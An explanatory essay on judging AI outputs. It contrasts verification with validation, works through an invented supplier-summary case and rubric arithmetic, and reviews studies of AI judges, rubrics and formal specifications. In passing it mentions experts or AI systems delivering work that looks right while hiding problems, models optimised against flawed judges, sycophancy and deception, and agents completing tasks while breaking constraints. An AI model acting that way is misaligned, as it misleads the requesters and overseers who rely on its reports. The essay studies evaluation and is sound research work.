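# Understanding what a task was for when judging AI outputs

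## Requesters, specifications, critics and evaluators

Evaluating an AI output, such as a summary, a computer program or a medical note, means deciding whether it is acceptable. People used to do this by reading the output, but in some fields they can no longer keep up. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions one vendor whose system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Evaluators therefore rely increasingly on critics, which are other models, tests and lists of criteria used to find flaws in an output or reach a verdict on it.

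People disagree about how much a human evaluator still needs to understand about a task once good critics are available. Some think no critic can replace the evaluator's own understanding of what the work was for. Others think the requester can write the purpose down for critics, or that a capable critic can infer the purpose or ask about it. Still others think the purpose becomes clear only while somebody is judging outputs. The disagreement is hard to follow without some vocabulary, part of which comes from software engineering and predates language models.

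### Roles

The requester is the person or body that wants the work done and will use the result. The purpose, or intent, is what the requester wants the output to achieve, whether or not anyone has stated it. The specification is everything written down about the task: the request and any accompanying requirements, tests and rubrics. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output.

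The evaluator is the human who decides whether an output is acceptable, and may or may not be the requester. A critic is a model or automated procedure that finds flaws in an output or scores it, either to help the evaluator or to replace them. A check is a single test or criterion that a critic applies. An evaluator grasps the task when they understand its purpose well enough to judge outputs that nobody foresaw when writing the specification.

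### An example: the supplier summary

A manager asks an AI system for a 500-word summary of 40 incident reports. The board will use the summary to decide whether to drop a supplier, which had a part in 9 of the incidents. The request mentions neither the board nor the supplier. (The case is invented, but nothing about it is unusual.)

The summary is accurate, covers all 40 incidents and keeps to length, so a critic that checks those three things passes it. But it groups the incidents by type and lists the 9 under "equipment". The board members have come to discuss one supplier, and they cannot use the summary because it does not mention that supplier.

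The summary contains no false sentences. A safety engineer who wanted to know which kinds of failure were most common might find "equipment" the right heading, so the same 500 words could be good work for one requester and worthless for another. Someone can see the fault only by comparing the summary with the decision that depends on it.

The critic made no mistake either. A checker error occurs when a critic passes an output that does not meet the written criterion, as it would have done by passing a 700-word summary. The supplier summary is a specification gap, meaning that the output meets every written criterion but still fails the purpose. A more accurate critic will make fewer checker errors, but it will not close a specification gap unless it also has information about the purpose.

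### Who judges

It makes a large difference who evaluates the output. If the manager who requested the summary also evaluates it, they will probably look for the supplier straight away. But a manager in a hurry may see a tidy page of the right length and forward it.

The manager might instead give the job to a colleague who knows the purpose, such as a deputy who attended the meeting where the board raised the supplier. The deputy's understanding of the task is limited to what they heard and remember, but it is enough to catch this failure.

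In many organisations, though, the judge is a hired rater who sees only the request. The rater can count the words, check that all 40 incidents are included and compare each statement with the reports, and will then pass the summary. More care would not help, because the rater has the same material as the critic. Experience might help, because a rater who has seen many such requests may guess that the summary is meant to inform a decision, but the rater has nobody to confirm this with.

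Findings about one of these arrangements therefore do not necessarily apply to the others. A critic that helps a hired rater find factual errors may add little for a manager who already knows what to look for, and the reverse can also be true.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers ran into the same difficulty decades ago, when programs met their written requirements but customers could not use them. Barry Boehm gave the standard vocabulary for this problem. He wrote about it in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and again in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reports that Boehm (1984) distinguished verification ("am I building the product right?") from validation ("am I building the right product?").

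Verification compares the output with the specification, and validation compares it with the need. The supplier summary passes verification but fails validation.

The two activities are easy to confuse because people call both of them testing. Pezzè and Young point this out in *Software Testing and Analysis* and insist that gauging usefulness and verifying a product differ in their goals and approach. They define correctness narrowly, as consistency with a specification, and by that definition the supplier summary is correct. This narrow definition is attractive because it settles arguments. Pezzè and Young want a specification precise enough that nobody can disagree about whether a given behaviour is acceptable. One reason automated checking has gone much further with verification than with validation is that a requirement like a 500-word limit meets that standard, while "useful to the board"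 does not.

### Zave and Jackson's condition

Boehm's two questions distinguish meeting a specification from meeting a need, but they do not explain how a product can do the first without the second. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained this in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), a paper on what it means to finish working out the requirements for a piece of software. Looking back on the paper, Zave writes that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing", where the environment is the part of the world in which the software will operate. Customers want something in that environment to change, and the software is only a means to that change.

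The framework sorts statements into three groups. According to the definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from the paper, a requirement (R) expresses what the customer desires. A statement of domain knowledge (K) describes how the environment is, with or without the machine. A specification (S) is also a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly and that supports the requirements. The condition is

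K, S ⊢ R

which reads: from the domain knowledge and the specification together, one can prove the requirements.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through a small case, the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that entries should never exceed payments. The software cannot observe an entry. It can register a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile bridge the distance: pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, and a locked barrier will not move. The first fact means that entries can never outnumber pushes. If the specification now tells the software to keep the barrier locked whenever pushes have caught up with coins, pushes can never outnumber coins. Hence

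entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The left-hand inequality follows from K alone. The right-hand one needs both S, which specifies when the software should lock the barrier, and the fact in K that a locked barrier will not move. The requirement therefore follows only from K and S together.

If K is wrong, the argument fails even though the software still meets its specification. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, use a version with a public park, where K must include the fact that the fence is too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under. If the fence is low, the turnstile still works as specified, but people get in free. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the same condition to machine-learning systems and warns that requirements can fail even when the specification looks correct, if assumptions about the environment are incomplete or stop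 being true.

### The condition applied to the summary

For the supplier summary the three parts look like this:

- R: after reading the summary, the board can tell how far the supplier was involved in the incidents.
- K: the board will read the summary and not the 40 reports; the supplier had a part in 9 incidents; nobody can tell from the type of an incident which supplier was involved.
- S: the summary has at most 500 words, covers all 40 incidents and contains only accurate statements.

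K and S together do not prove R. The summary is a counterexample, because everything in K is true, the text satisfies S, and R is false. This was already the case before the AI system wrote anything, since the request allowed a summary of this kind.

A critic that has only S can test whether the output meets S. To do so it needs the summary, the reports and the three criteria, and it may do this better than a tired human would. It cannot test whether meeting S is enough to secure R, because that depends on K and R, which it does not have. A critic with access to the reports has a fragment of K, since the supplier's name appears in 9 of them. But the reports will also contain sites, dates, shifts and machine types, and nothing in them marks the supplier as the detail that matters.

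Godfrey and colleagues tell their students that when the proof fails, the requirements may be unreasonable, the system may do too little, or the designers may have assumed too little about the environment. Here S requires too little. The manager could add one line, "state how many incidents involve each supplier", which any competent critic could then check. The manager could instead leave S alone and change the environment, for instance by giving the board a list of incidents by supplier along with the summary. Either repair requires someone who knows about the board's decision.

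Zave and Jackson treated logic as only part of requirements work. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes their full list of five conditions for completing that work, and the proof is the fourth. Before it, someone must have checked informally that the requirements are acceptable to the customer and together express "all the customer's desires", and that the domain knowledge is true. The proof therefore depends on informal checks, which Zave and Jackson left to conversation and observation. They were writing in 1997 and did not have in mind a machine that could hold such a conversation.

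The framework does not settle how broadly to define a task's purpose, which limits its use for judging AI outputs. Jackson and Zave ask whether the zoo's requirement is really about a turnstile, about admitting visitors, or about the zoo's profits, in which case a developer might recommend selling the land. They fix the level by writing down which events the requirement is about, and they leave the choice of requirements to the customer. The manager's case raises the same question. The board wants to decide about a supplier, presumably because it wants fewer incidents, and it presumably wants fewer incidents because they cost money or hurt people. An evaluator will start rewriting the task if they define its purpose too broadly, or end up counting words if they define it too narrowly.

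The other limit is that a specification can only pass or fail the condition. As Jureta observes, all specifications that pass count as equally good, and choosing the best one requires a comparison that the original condition doesn't include. Many different summaries would let the board see the supplier's part in the incidents, but the board might need only a glance at one and ten minutes with another. An evaluator will usually care about that difference.

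### Kinds of critic in use in 2026

Critics differ in how much they can read into an output, and so in which checks they can carry out.

The oldest kind is the test suite, a collection of small programs that run or inspect an output and compare the result with an expected one. It suits computer code and any property that a fixed rule can decide. Abou Mrad and colleagues give dose arithmetic as a clinical example. For the supplier summary, a test suite could count the words and confirm that all 40 report numbers appear, but it could do little else that would be useful.

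Judging whether the summary is accurate requires interpretation, so evaluators use AI judges for it. Abou Mrad and colleagues define an AI judge as a model that applies explicit criteria to another system's work and gives a verdict for people or other software to use. The criteria are usually written as a rubric. Some judges also use tools to inspect the steps an AI agent took to reach its answer. Reward models, which developers use in training, are similar but score outputs without written criteria, so an evaluator cannot simply read what they reward.

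Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example close to the supplier case. An AI scribe, a model that drafts the record of a consultation, leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. If the judge's rubric has no item on follow-up instructions, which is a specification gap, the note can pass and enter the record without the warning. Calibrating the judge against clinicians makes it apply its criteria more consistently, but they stress that it cannot supply a criterion the rubric omits. Even after someone adds the missing item, the judge may still miss the omission, which would then be a checker error. They report that across eight judge designs, models distinguished an intact note from the same note with one fact removed little better than chance, and that judges explicitly instructed to check completeness did no better. Detection partly recovered only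 when the procedure compared every fact in the transcript with the note.

How people use the verdict also matters. A clinician may see the judge's score alongside a case they are already reviewing, or the score may decide which version of the scribe goes into use. If the score decides, the judge has taken the evaluator's place, whether or not anyone intended that. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a team that keeps whatever scores highest may then make the missed omission more common in future notes.

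Critique-writing models produce comments in ordinary language and leave the verdict to a human. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early set of these models, trained at OpenAI to help people find flaws in summaries. The model received a question and an answer and wrote an objection. In one sample, the question was about the setting of a story, the answer described a medieval kingdom, and the model's objection was that the story was set in a video game. The people who judged such answers worked from a passage and a question, and no requester was waiting to use the result.

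Given the manager's request and the summary, a model of this kind could well object that the summary names no suppliers, gives no dates, or doesn't say which sites had the most incidents. The manager and the deputy would know at once which of these comments to act on, but all three would sound reasonable to the hired rater, who would have no way to rank them.

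## The case that the evaluator must understand the purpose

The hired rater could not rank the objections to the supplier summary because they could not tell from the request what the board needed. Some people conclude from cases like this that no critic can replace the evaluator's own understanding of the purpose. They accept that better critics will find more flaws, but they think only a person who knows what the work was for can decide which flaws matter and notice when an output passes every check but is of no use.

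Three arguments support this view. The first is about the information a critic has, the second is about what happens when people delegate work they do not understand, and the third is about whether anyone can write down the relevant knowledge.

### The argument from information

A critic that sees only the request and the output must judge that output the same way for any two people who made the same request, even if they wanted different things. The manager and the safety engineer made the same request and got the same summary, but only the engineer can use it, so the critic will be wrong about one of them, however capable it is.

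*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and the available context together do not determine what the user wants done. The same words can therefore be clear in one setting and underspecified in another.

A single ambiguous verb can make it hard to judge an output without knowing what the task was for. One instruction in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, used the word "finalize", which could mean either saving or sending. Claude Opus 4.7 took it to mean saving, which happened to be safe. No model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of the test's five cases with ambiguous verbs. These models were doing the work, not judging it, but a critic given only the same instruction would have had no better grounds for deciding whether saving was right.

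Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that requesters who ask for a summary of incident reports have one of three purposes:

- 60% want to know which types of failure are most common;
- 30% want to decide about a supplier;
- 10% want to compare sites.

The summary groups the incidents by type, so it serves only the 60% of requesters who need that grouping. A critic that reads perfectly can identify every purpose the summary would serve, but not which purpose this requester has. Passing the summary is wrong 40% of the time and failing it is wrong 60% of the time, so passing is the better policy. No critic with the same information can get its error rate below 40%. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error rate.

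Now suppose the critic also learns that the request came from the safety department, which raises the probability of the first purpose from 0.6 to 0.9. The critic is then wrong 10% of the time. An evaluator who knows the purpose for certain but misreads 15% of outputs is wrong 15% of the time, so the critic is the better judge. They would be equally accurate if the context raised the probability only to 0.85.

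Critics misread outputs too. If p is the probability that the requester has the purpose the output serves, and m is the share of outputs that the judge misreads, then a judge who goes by the likeliest purpose is wrong with probability

p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − m)

The left-hand term covers requesters whom the output serves and whose output the judge misreads. The right-hand term covers requesters whom the output does not serve and whose output the judge reads correctly, and so passes. For different judges this gives:

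| Judge | p | m | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader with the request only | 0.6 | 0 | 40% |
| Hired rater with the request only | 0.6 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Evaluator who knows the purpose | 1 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Perfect reader with context | 0.9 | 0 | 10% |
| Imperfect critic with context | 0.9 | 0.10 | 18% |

The hired rater does slightly worse than the critic when both have the same information. Being human gives the rater no advantage, because the argument depends on who has information about the task's purpose. A critic given context beats the knowledgeable evaluator only if it misreads fewer than about 6% of outputs.

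These figures assume that the judge must pass or fail the output and cannot ask a question, that each requester has exactly one purpose, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If passing a useless summary is twice as bad as rejecting a useful one, the critic that has only the request should reject, because passing has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.6. It would then reject a summary that 60% of requesters could use. The result also depends on the output. A summary that grouped the incidents by type and also named the supplier would serve 90% of requesters, and the critic could pass it without knowing which of the two purposes the requester had.

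Adding evaluators can also reduce errors from misreading, but not errors from not knowing the purpose. The critic's 40% is an average over requesters. For a manager who wants to decide about a supplier, the critic is wrong every time, and adding more critics with the same information changes nothing. If three evaluators know the purpose and misread 15% of outputs independently of each other, their majority verdict is wrong about 6% of the time, a lower error rate than that of the critic with context. Real readers probably misread the same hard passages, so the true gain would be smaller.

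The argument is therefore strong when context leaves several purposes open, the output suits only some of them, and the evaluator reads reliably. It weakens as critics learn more about the requester, and how much they can learn is an empirical question. It shows that the judge needs information about the purpose, but not that the judge has to be a person.

In practice, some of that information is never documented. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, examines coding tasks built from real changes to software projects and checked by tests. It describes every automatic check as "only a proxy for human intent, never the intent itself". What a project's maintainers wanted may depend on offline discussions or on conventions that the task description leaves out. Some descriptions pointed to private Slack conversations, and some tests required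 the output to reproduce a typo.

The team also built an AI judge to decide whether a task's tests matched its description. When they gave the judge the fix that the maintainers had accepted, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose slightly, from 78.7 to 81.2.

### The argument from delegation

Using critics is a way of delegating judgement, and people have long experience of delegating to each other. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth draws on that experience to argue against having AI systems do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries and fails to explain that this is impossible.

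Wentworth thinks this happens by default when people delegate thinking that they could not do themselves. A well-meaning expert may ignore the muddled request and deliver what the client needs. But the expert may also guess the client's wishes wrongly, or deliver something that looks right and conceal the problems. The two sides may also wrongly believe they have understood each other. Clients often don't notice these failures, so they cannot fix them by trying again.

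He therefore expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck. A better expert does not remove that bottleneck, and the client may not find one, since recognising an expert takes some expertise. A better interface could prevent many mistakes, but its designer has to be an expert, or work closely with one, to know which mistakes to prevent. He advises clients to learn more about the subject, and expects even partial understanding to help.

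If this is right, a critic does not solve the client's problem. Using a critic is like hiring a second expert to check the first, and a client who cannot judge the work now has to judge the criticism, much as the hired rater did.

Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that the argument "proves way too much", because people delegate thinking successfully all the time, and most office jobs consist almost entirely of delegated thinking. They can do so because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it.

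Wentworth replied that most of the successes are special cases in which the client could have done the work themselves, only wants to keep up appearances, or is buying something standardised, such as a simple mortgage or will. He also doubted that easy checking is what usually protects clients. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work.

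Paulson answered that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone and the head of Boeing could not design an aeroplane, and that neither case fits any of these explanations. Wentworth replied that a leader need only be able to do any given piece of the work, down to standard parts. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically could and Cook could not, and that Boeing's planes are probably far from optimal. This reply is weak because it consists of guesses and replaces the claim that delegation fails with the claim that the product could have been better, which is hard to refute.

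A commenter called DirectedEvolution made a stronger point, that many things are hard to build but easy to judge. Everyone could see that the Apollo 11 astronauts had landed on the moon and come back, and a conventional trial could show that a Covid vaccine worked. On this account, a non-expert can delegate a project if a non-expert can tell whether it succeeded, the client can describe the result well enough to offer a credible reward for it, and some group of experts can achieve it. Jobs needed to judge whether a combined phone, music player and computer made business sense, and what made a prototype easy or difficult to use, but he did not need to be able to design the iPhone's components. Wentworth accepted most of this and added that people can verify more as they understand more.

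The client in the sketch does not know how to do the work or what she needs, two deficiencies that rarely occur together. In DirectedEvolution's account, Jobs could manage without knowing much of the engineering, but he had to know what the phone was for.

Wentworth's own example supports the same conclusion. His uncle, who works in the septic business, hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers, and the result was a mess. When Simon Fischer remarked that people don't need to code to see that software is slow and buggy, Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed. But the uncle could not pick out a competent developer, and probably did not realise how much better the app could have been. Knowing what the app was for was enough for him to see that it served him badly, but would not have been enough to find a hidden fault, such as a security hole that exposed his customers'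 addresses. A critic that understood code could have helped him find such faults.

Standardised products are an exception to the view that the evaluator must understand the purpose. Someone who buys a simple will may have little idea what a will has to achieve, but usually gets a sound one anyway, because thousands of earlier clients wanted much the same thing and lawyers have built that purpose into the product. The same probably holds for many routine jobs people give to AI systems.

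Steven Byrnes raised a different difficulty. If people are too ignorant to recognise a good solution to the alignment problem, they will also fail when they do the research themselves. Similarly, in ordinary tasks, going back to human judges will not help when nobody involved knows the purpose.

### Fields where evaluation is easy or hard

Fischer also said that Wentworth's argument would prove P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe this claim is false. Wentworth answered that the theory behind it always starts from a formal specification, so the question "does the spec actually match what we want?" never comes up. People who say that checking is easier than doing usually mean checking against a specification, which Boehm calls verification. Whether it is also easier to check an output against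 a need depends on the field.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts fields by how people evaluate the work. In the easiest to evaluate, which he calls "number go up", evaluators check whether an exact measure has improved. In "normal science", which includes biology and physics, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was useful or an interpretation fits the data, but experiments limit the reasonable answers and reviewers can check the mathematics. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because observation and mathematics could test it.

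He is fairly optimistic about delegating work in the first two groups and worries most about conceptual research. He also doubts that AI assistance can always make up for what an evaluator lacks. A huge team of crowd workers would be in a poor position to evaluate new string theory research, even if someone split the job into small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points.

When people cannot judge an output directly, they can judge the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputation and its peer review. Similarly, people can judge a critic by its record on outputs they could check themselves. But a critic's record on tasks with one purpose may be misleading for tasks with another. If a critic had correctly approved a hundred summaries for safety engineers, the manager would have good reason to trust it but would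 still receive a summary that was wrong for its purpose.

Newer work gives some support to Carlsmith's ordering. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures of the kind public benchmarks can measure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced their target failures. This counts against a broad reading of Wentworth's argument, since people did hand over alignment research and got useful results. However, the benchmarks already fixed what counted as success, so the experiment does not show whether the AI systems could have worked out what should count.

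At the other extreme, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what to measure when testing whether an advanced AI system is safe. Researchers can't safely put the system in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does, so they have to measure a proxy, such as honesty. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research on such tasks to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. The researchers in this example know that the purpose is to find out whether a system is safe, but knowing this is not enough for them to judge the result.

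Carlsmith's ordering also barely covers specification gaps, which can occur where evaluation is easiest. The supplier summary had such a gap even though it met its word limit, which can be checked exactly.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

Some people think that no matter how long a requester spends explaining a task's purpose, the explanation will leave out something essential, because part of what the requester knows is tacit, meaning that they can use it but cannot fully put it into words. Naur (1985) made this argument about computer programs in *Programming as Theory Building*. He held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he called this understanding a theory. A person who has a theory of an activity,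 in this sense, can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language and a different computer, and group A gave them the annotated program text, much of the written design discussion, and personal advice.

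Group B then proposed ways of adding the new features and sent them to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals ignored facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation, and instead used patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. With that help, group B got the compiler they wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

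A test suite would probably not have caught the patches. As Naur points out, programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour. The damage shows only when somebody needs to change the program again.

Naur also argued that better documentation would not solve the problem. To extend a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that nobody can state criteria for such resemblances, any more than for the likeness between two faces or two tunes. He concluded that it is "strictly impossible" to recover the theory of a program from its documentation alone. New programmers can acquire it only by working closely with people who already have it.

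An evaluator faces the same difficulty when an output approaches the task in a way nobody foresaw. They have to judge whether it serves the purpose as well as the outputs the specification describes, or only looks similar to them.

Naur's evidence is limited to two cases, drawn from his own experience or from people who were directly involved, with no comparison group. Besides the compiler, he describes a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who had worked on it since the design stage easily cleared up problems that trained users with full documentation could not solve. In the compiler case, the relevant facts were in the documentation and Group B failed to use them, so the case does not show that such knowledge cannot be written down. A critic that compared every proposal with every page of the documentation might have caught some of the patches.

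The comparison with faces and tunes is also weaker now, because software has learned to recognise both from examples, without anyone stating the criteria. So even if no list of rules captures the purpose of a task, a machine might still learn it. A narrower part of Naur's argument still holds. Written criteria do not convey everything. A learner also needs examples and contact with people who know the work, and a critic given only a rubric and an output has had neither.

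The blog essay *Holding A Theory* applies Naur's argument to language models. Its author finds them very good at following the traces of a theory in existing code, but compares the difficulty of working with them to the trouble with group B. This is one person's impression, though it fits the narrower version of the argument.

### What the evaluator has to know

Judging by the three arguments, to understand a task an evaluator first needs to know what decision the output serves. For the supplier summary, they can then ask whether the board could decide about the supplier from this page, which the specification doesn't mention. A small change in the decision can reverse the evaluator's verdict. If the board had already agreed to keep the supplier and wanted to know which machines to replace, grouping the incidents by type would have been sensible.

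The evaluator also has to know who will use the output, what they already know and how much time they have. The board members have not read the 40 reports and will spend a few minutes on the summary. An engineer at the supplier would want part numbers, which would mean nothing to the board.

The requester may also have requirements they never stated. If the supplier's lawyers will see the board's papers, for example, the summary should not speculate about blame. Evaluators can easily miss a breach of such a requirement. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares how AI agents perform with full instructions and with instructions in which one part is missing or ambiguous. Without a clear goal, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, and some agents stopped to ask for information. Without a clear constraint, agents mostly finished the job but broke the rule. Completion fell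 by only 2.1 points, while compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The benchmark's designers could count these violations because they knew the rules, but an evaluator who did not know them would have seen a finished piece of work.

A requester could explain all of this to a deputy or a critic in a few sentences. It is harder to explain in advance which requirements the evaluator may trade away, because that depends on what the output provides in return. Under Zave and Jackson's condition, every requirement must hold, but the manager would gladly accept a 540-word summary that named the supplier, or one that left out three trivial incidents to make room for a table of suppliers. They would refuse the extra 40 words if the board's software cut off documents at 500. Naur's argument is strongest here, because nobody can list every trade-off that might arise.

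Finally, the evaluator has to know which true criticisms do not matter. A critic might correctly point out that the summary omits the dates and sites, but an AI system that added them might use up the words needed for the supplier. As critics improve, they will make more true comments of this kind, and the evaluator will have to set more of them aside.

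## The case that the purpose can be written down for critics

The manager could have told a deputy in a few sentences what the summary was for, and typed the same sentences into the request. People who think the purpose can be written down for critics see a missed purpose as a fault in the specification, to be fixed by writing a fuller or clearer one. On this view, the evaluator's understanding matters mainly at the start, when somebody writes it down. A critic can then apply the text to any number of outputs.

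The argument from information supports this view as much as the previous one. In the invented example used there, a sentence about the board would raise the critic's chance of working from the right purpose from 60% to nearly 100%. Even a critic that misread 10% of outputs would then make fewer mistakes than the knowledgeable evaluator. How well this works depends on how much of a purpose can be written down, and on the kind of text.

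### Weighted rubrics

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic formula for scoring an output against a weighted rubric. For a request x and an output y, the score is

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where cₖ is the k-th criterion, wₖ is its weight, and s(cₖ, x, y) is the critic's score for the output on that criterion.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer medical questions, uses a version in which the critic only decides whether the output meets each criterion. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), physicians write the criteria, and each carries between −10 and +10 points. The score for an answer is

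score = (points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

A manager who remembered the supplier could write this rubric for the summary:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Covers all 40 incidents | 5 |
| Groups the incidents by type | 4 |
| Has at most 500 words | 3 |
| States how many incidents involve each supplier | 8 |
| Contains a statement that the reports contradict | −10 |

The positive points add up to 20. The original summary earns 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 of them, or 60%. Without the supplier criterion, it would have scored 12 out of 12. A 540-word version that also gives the supplier figures earns 17 points, or 85%. A 500-word version that gives the figures but attributes 19 incidents to the supplier instead of 9 earns 20 − 10 = 10 points, or 50%.

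The weights crudely capture some of the manager's trade-offs, such as accepting 40 extra words to include the supplier figures. But a 900-word version would lose the same 3 points as the 540-word one. And if the board's software cut documents off at 500 words, 85% would be far too high a score.

Adding criteria does not always improve a rubric. Suppose the manager adds ten criteria about headings, dates and spelling, worth one point each, and the original summary meets them all. Its score rises from 12 out of 20 (60%) to 22 out of 30 (73%), but the board still cannot use it. The manager can keep such a summary from passing by making the supplier criterion a requirement, but has to know that this criterion matters more than the others.

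Small details of the scoring matter too. In the account above, a single answer can score below zero, and only the average over all answers has a floor. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a version that raises every negative score to zero, so a harmful answer scores no lower than an empty one.

A rubric also tends to leave out why one criterion counts for more than another. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, makes this objection to HealthBench and derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. No guideline covers the supplier summary. The 8 points make sense only to someone who knows about the board's decision, and anyone else would have to guess how to adapt the rubric for next month's reports.

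### Tests and formal specifications

Programmers have a stricter way to write down what they want, which is a specification that a machine can check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that AI systems should translate informal requests into such specifications. One of its examples is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Given the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], while another wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically write a program for the first interpretation without mentioning the second.

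Lahiri arranges specifications in a range from light to full:

- Tests state the right output for one particular input.
- Code contracts are conditions that the program checks while it runs, for example that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.
- Logical contracts are conditions in a specialised language such as Dafny, and a verifier tries to prove that they hold for every possible input.
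- Domain-specific languages allow a specification so complete that software can generate a correct program from it.

As an example of full specification, a system called 3DGen turned the prose of internet standards into verified programs for reading 20 network formats. Lahiri does not think every project needs this. He suggests that users begin with a few tests where the request is most likely to be ambiguous, and specify more only when they need more reliability.

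TiCoder, a system he helped to develop, chooses those tests. A developer types a request, and a language model generates several candidate programs and tests. The system looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs, then shows the developer one such input with a possible output to accept or reject. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer. In one example, the request is to find the shared elements of two lists. The developer accepts [2, 3] as the result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but rejects [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. The rejection shows that each shared element should appear only once, a requirement missing from the request.

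In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder, and they found the work less mentally demanding. That is a large gain for answering a few questions, but the study was small and its tasks came from benchmarks. Lahiri acknowledges that most results so far concern short, self-contained functions. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught only one bug in eight, though these included some that an older tool had missed.

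People who cannot program can also write checkable specifications, up to a point. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, had three AI coding systems build four web applications and found 23 distinct failures in which an application seemed to work but did not do what its user would expect. In one illustration, a shop displays "Discount applied!" but leaves the total unchanged. With FlowCheck, a user clicks on parts of the page to state a rule, such as that pressing a button must update the total, and software checks the code against it. FlowCheck caught all 30 violations that the researchers planted, while the best language model caught 26. The checker therefore rarely errs once a rule exists, but the rule language could express rules for only 11 of the 23 original failures, which is a better measure of how much of a user's intent such rules can capture.

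TiCoder has its own weakness, because it can ask a question only when its candidates disagree. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, asked six language models for a program to copy a file from one path to another using Ansible, a language for managing remote computers. Both paths were meant to be on the remote machine, but every program the models wrote copied the file there from the controlling machine. A system that compared these programs would have found nothing to ask about. The same would happen with the supplier summary if every candidate grouped the incidents by type.

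### Plain statements of the goal

Few requesters can express a purpose in Dafny, but most can write a sentence about it. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants on errands in a simulated world of businesses and people, and graded them using both automatic checks and such sentences. Software first checks the records and mailboxes to see what happened, then the log of the assistant's actions. A model grader judges whatever those checks cannot settle, using two criteria written in plain words. One describes the goal, and the other describes a protected outcome, meaning something the assistant must not cause or allow.

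In one task, the goal is for Carla, Evan's manager, to receive an email saying that Evan needs a day off. The protected outcome is that nobody tells Carla anything about Harriet's health. An email explaining that Evan had to take Harriet to hospital would achieve the goal but still be a failure.

The criteria can be this short because the researchers also wrote a long set of permission rules before the tests. Under these rules, a spending limit includes fees and applies to the total of all purchases in the task. A request to book something permits contacting the business involved, but nobody else. Another person in an email thread cannot give permission on the user's behalf.

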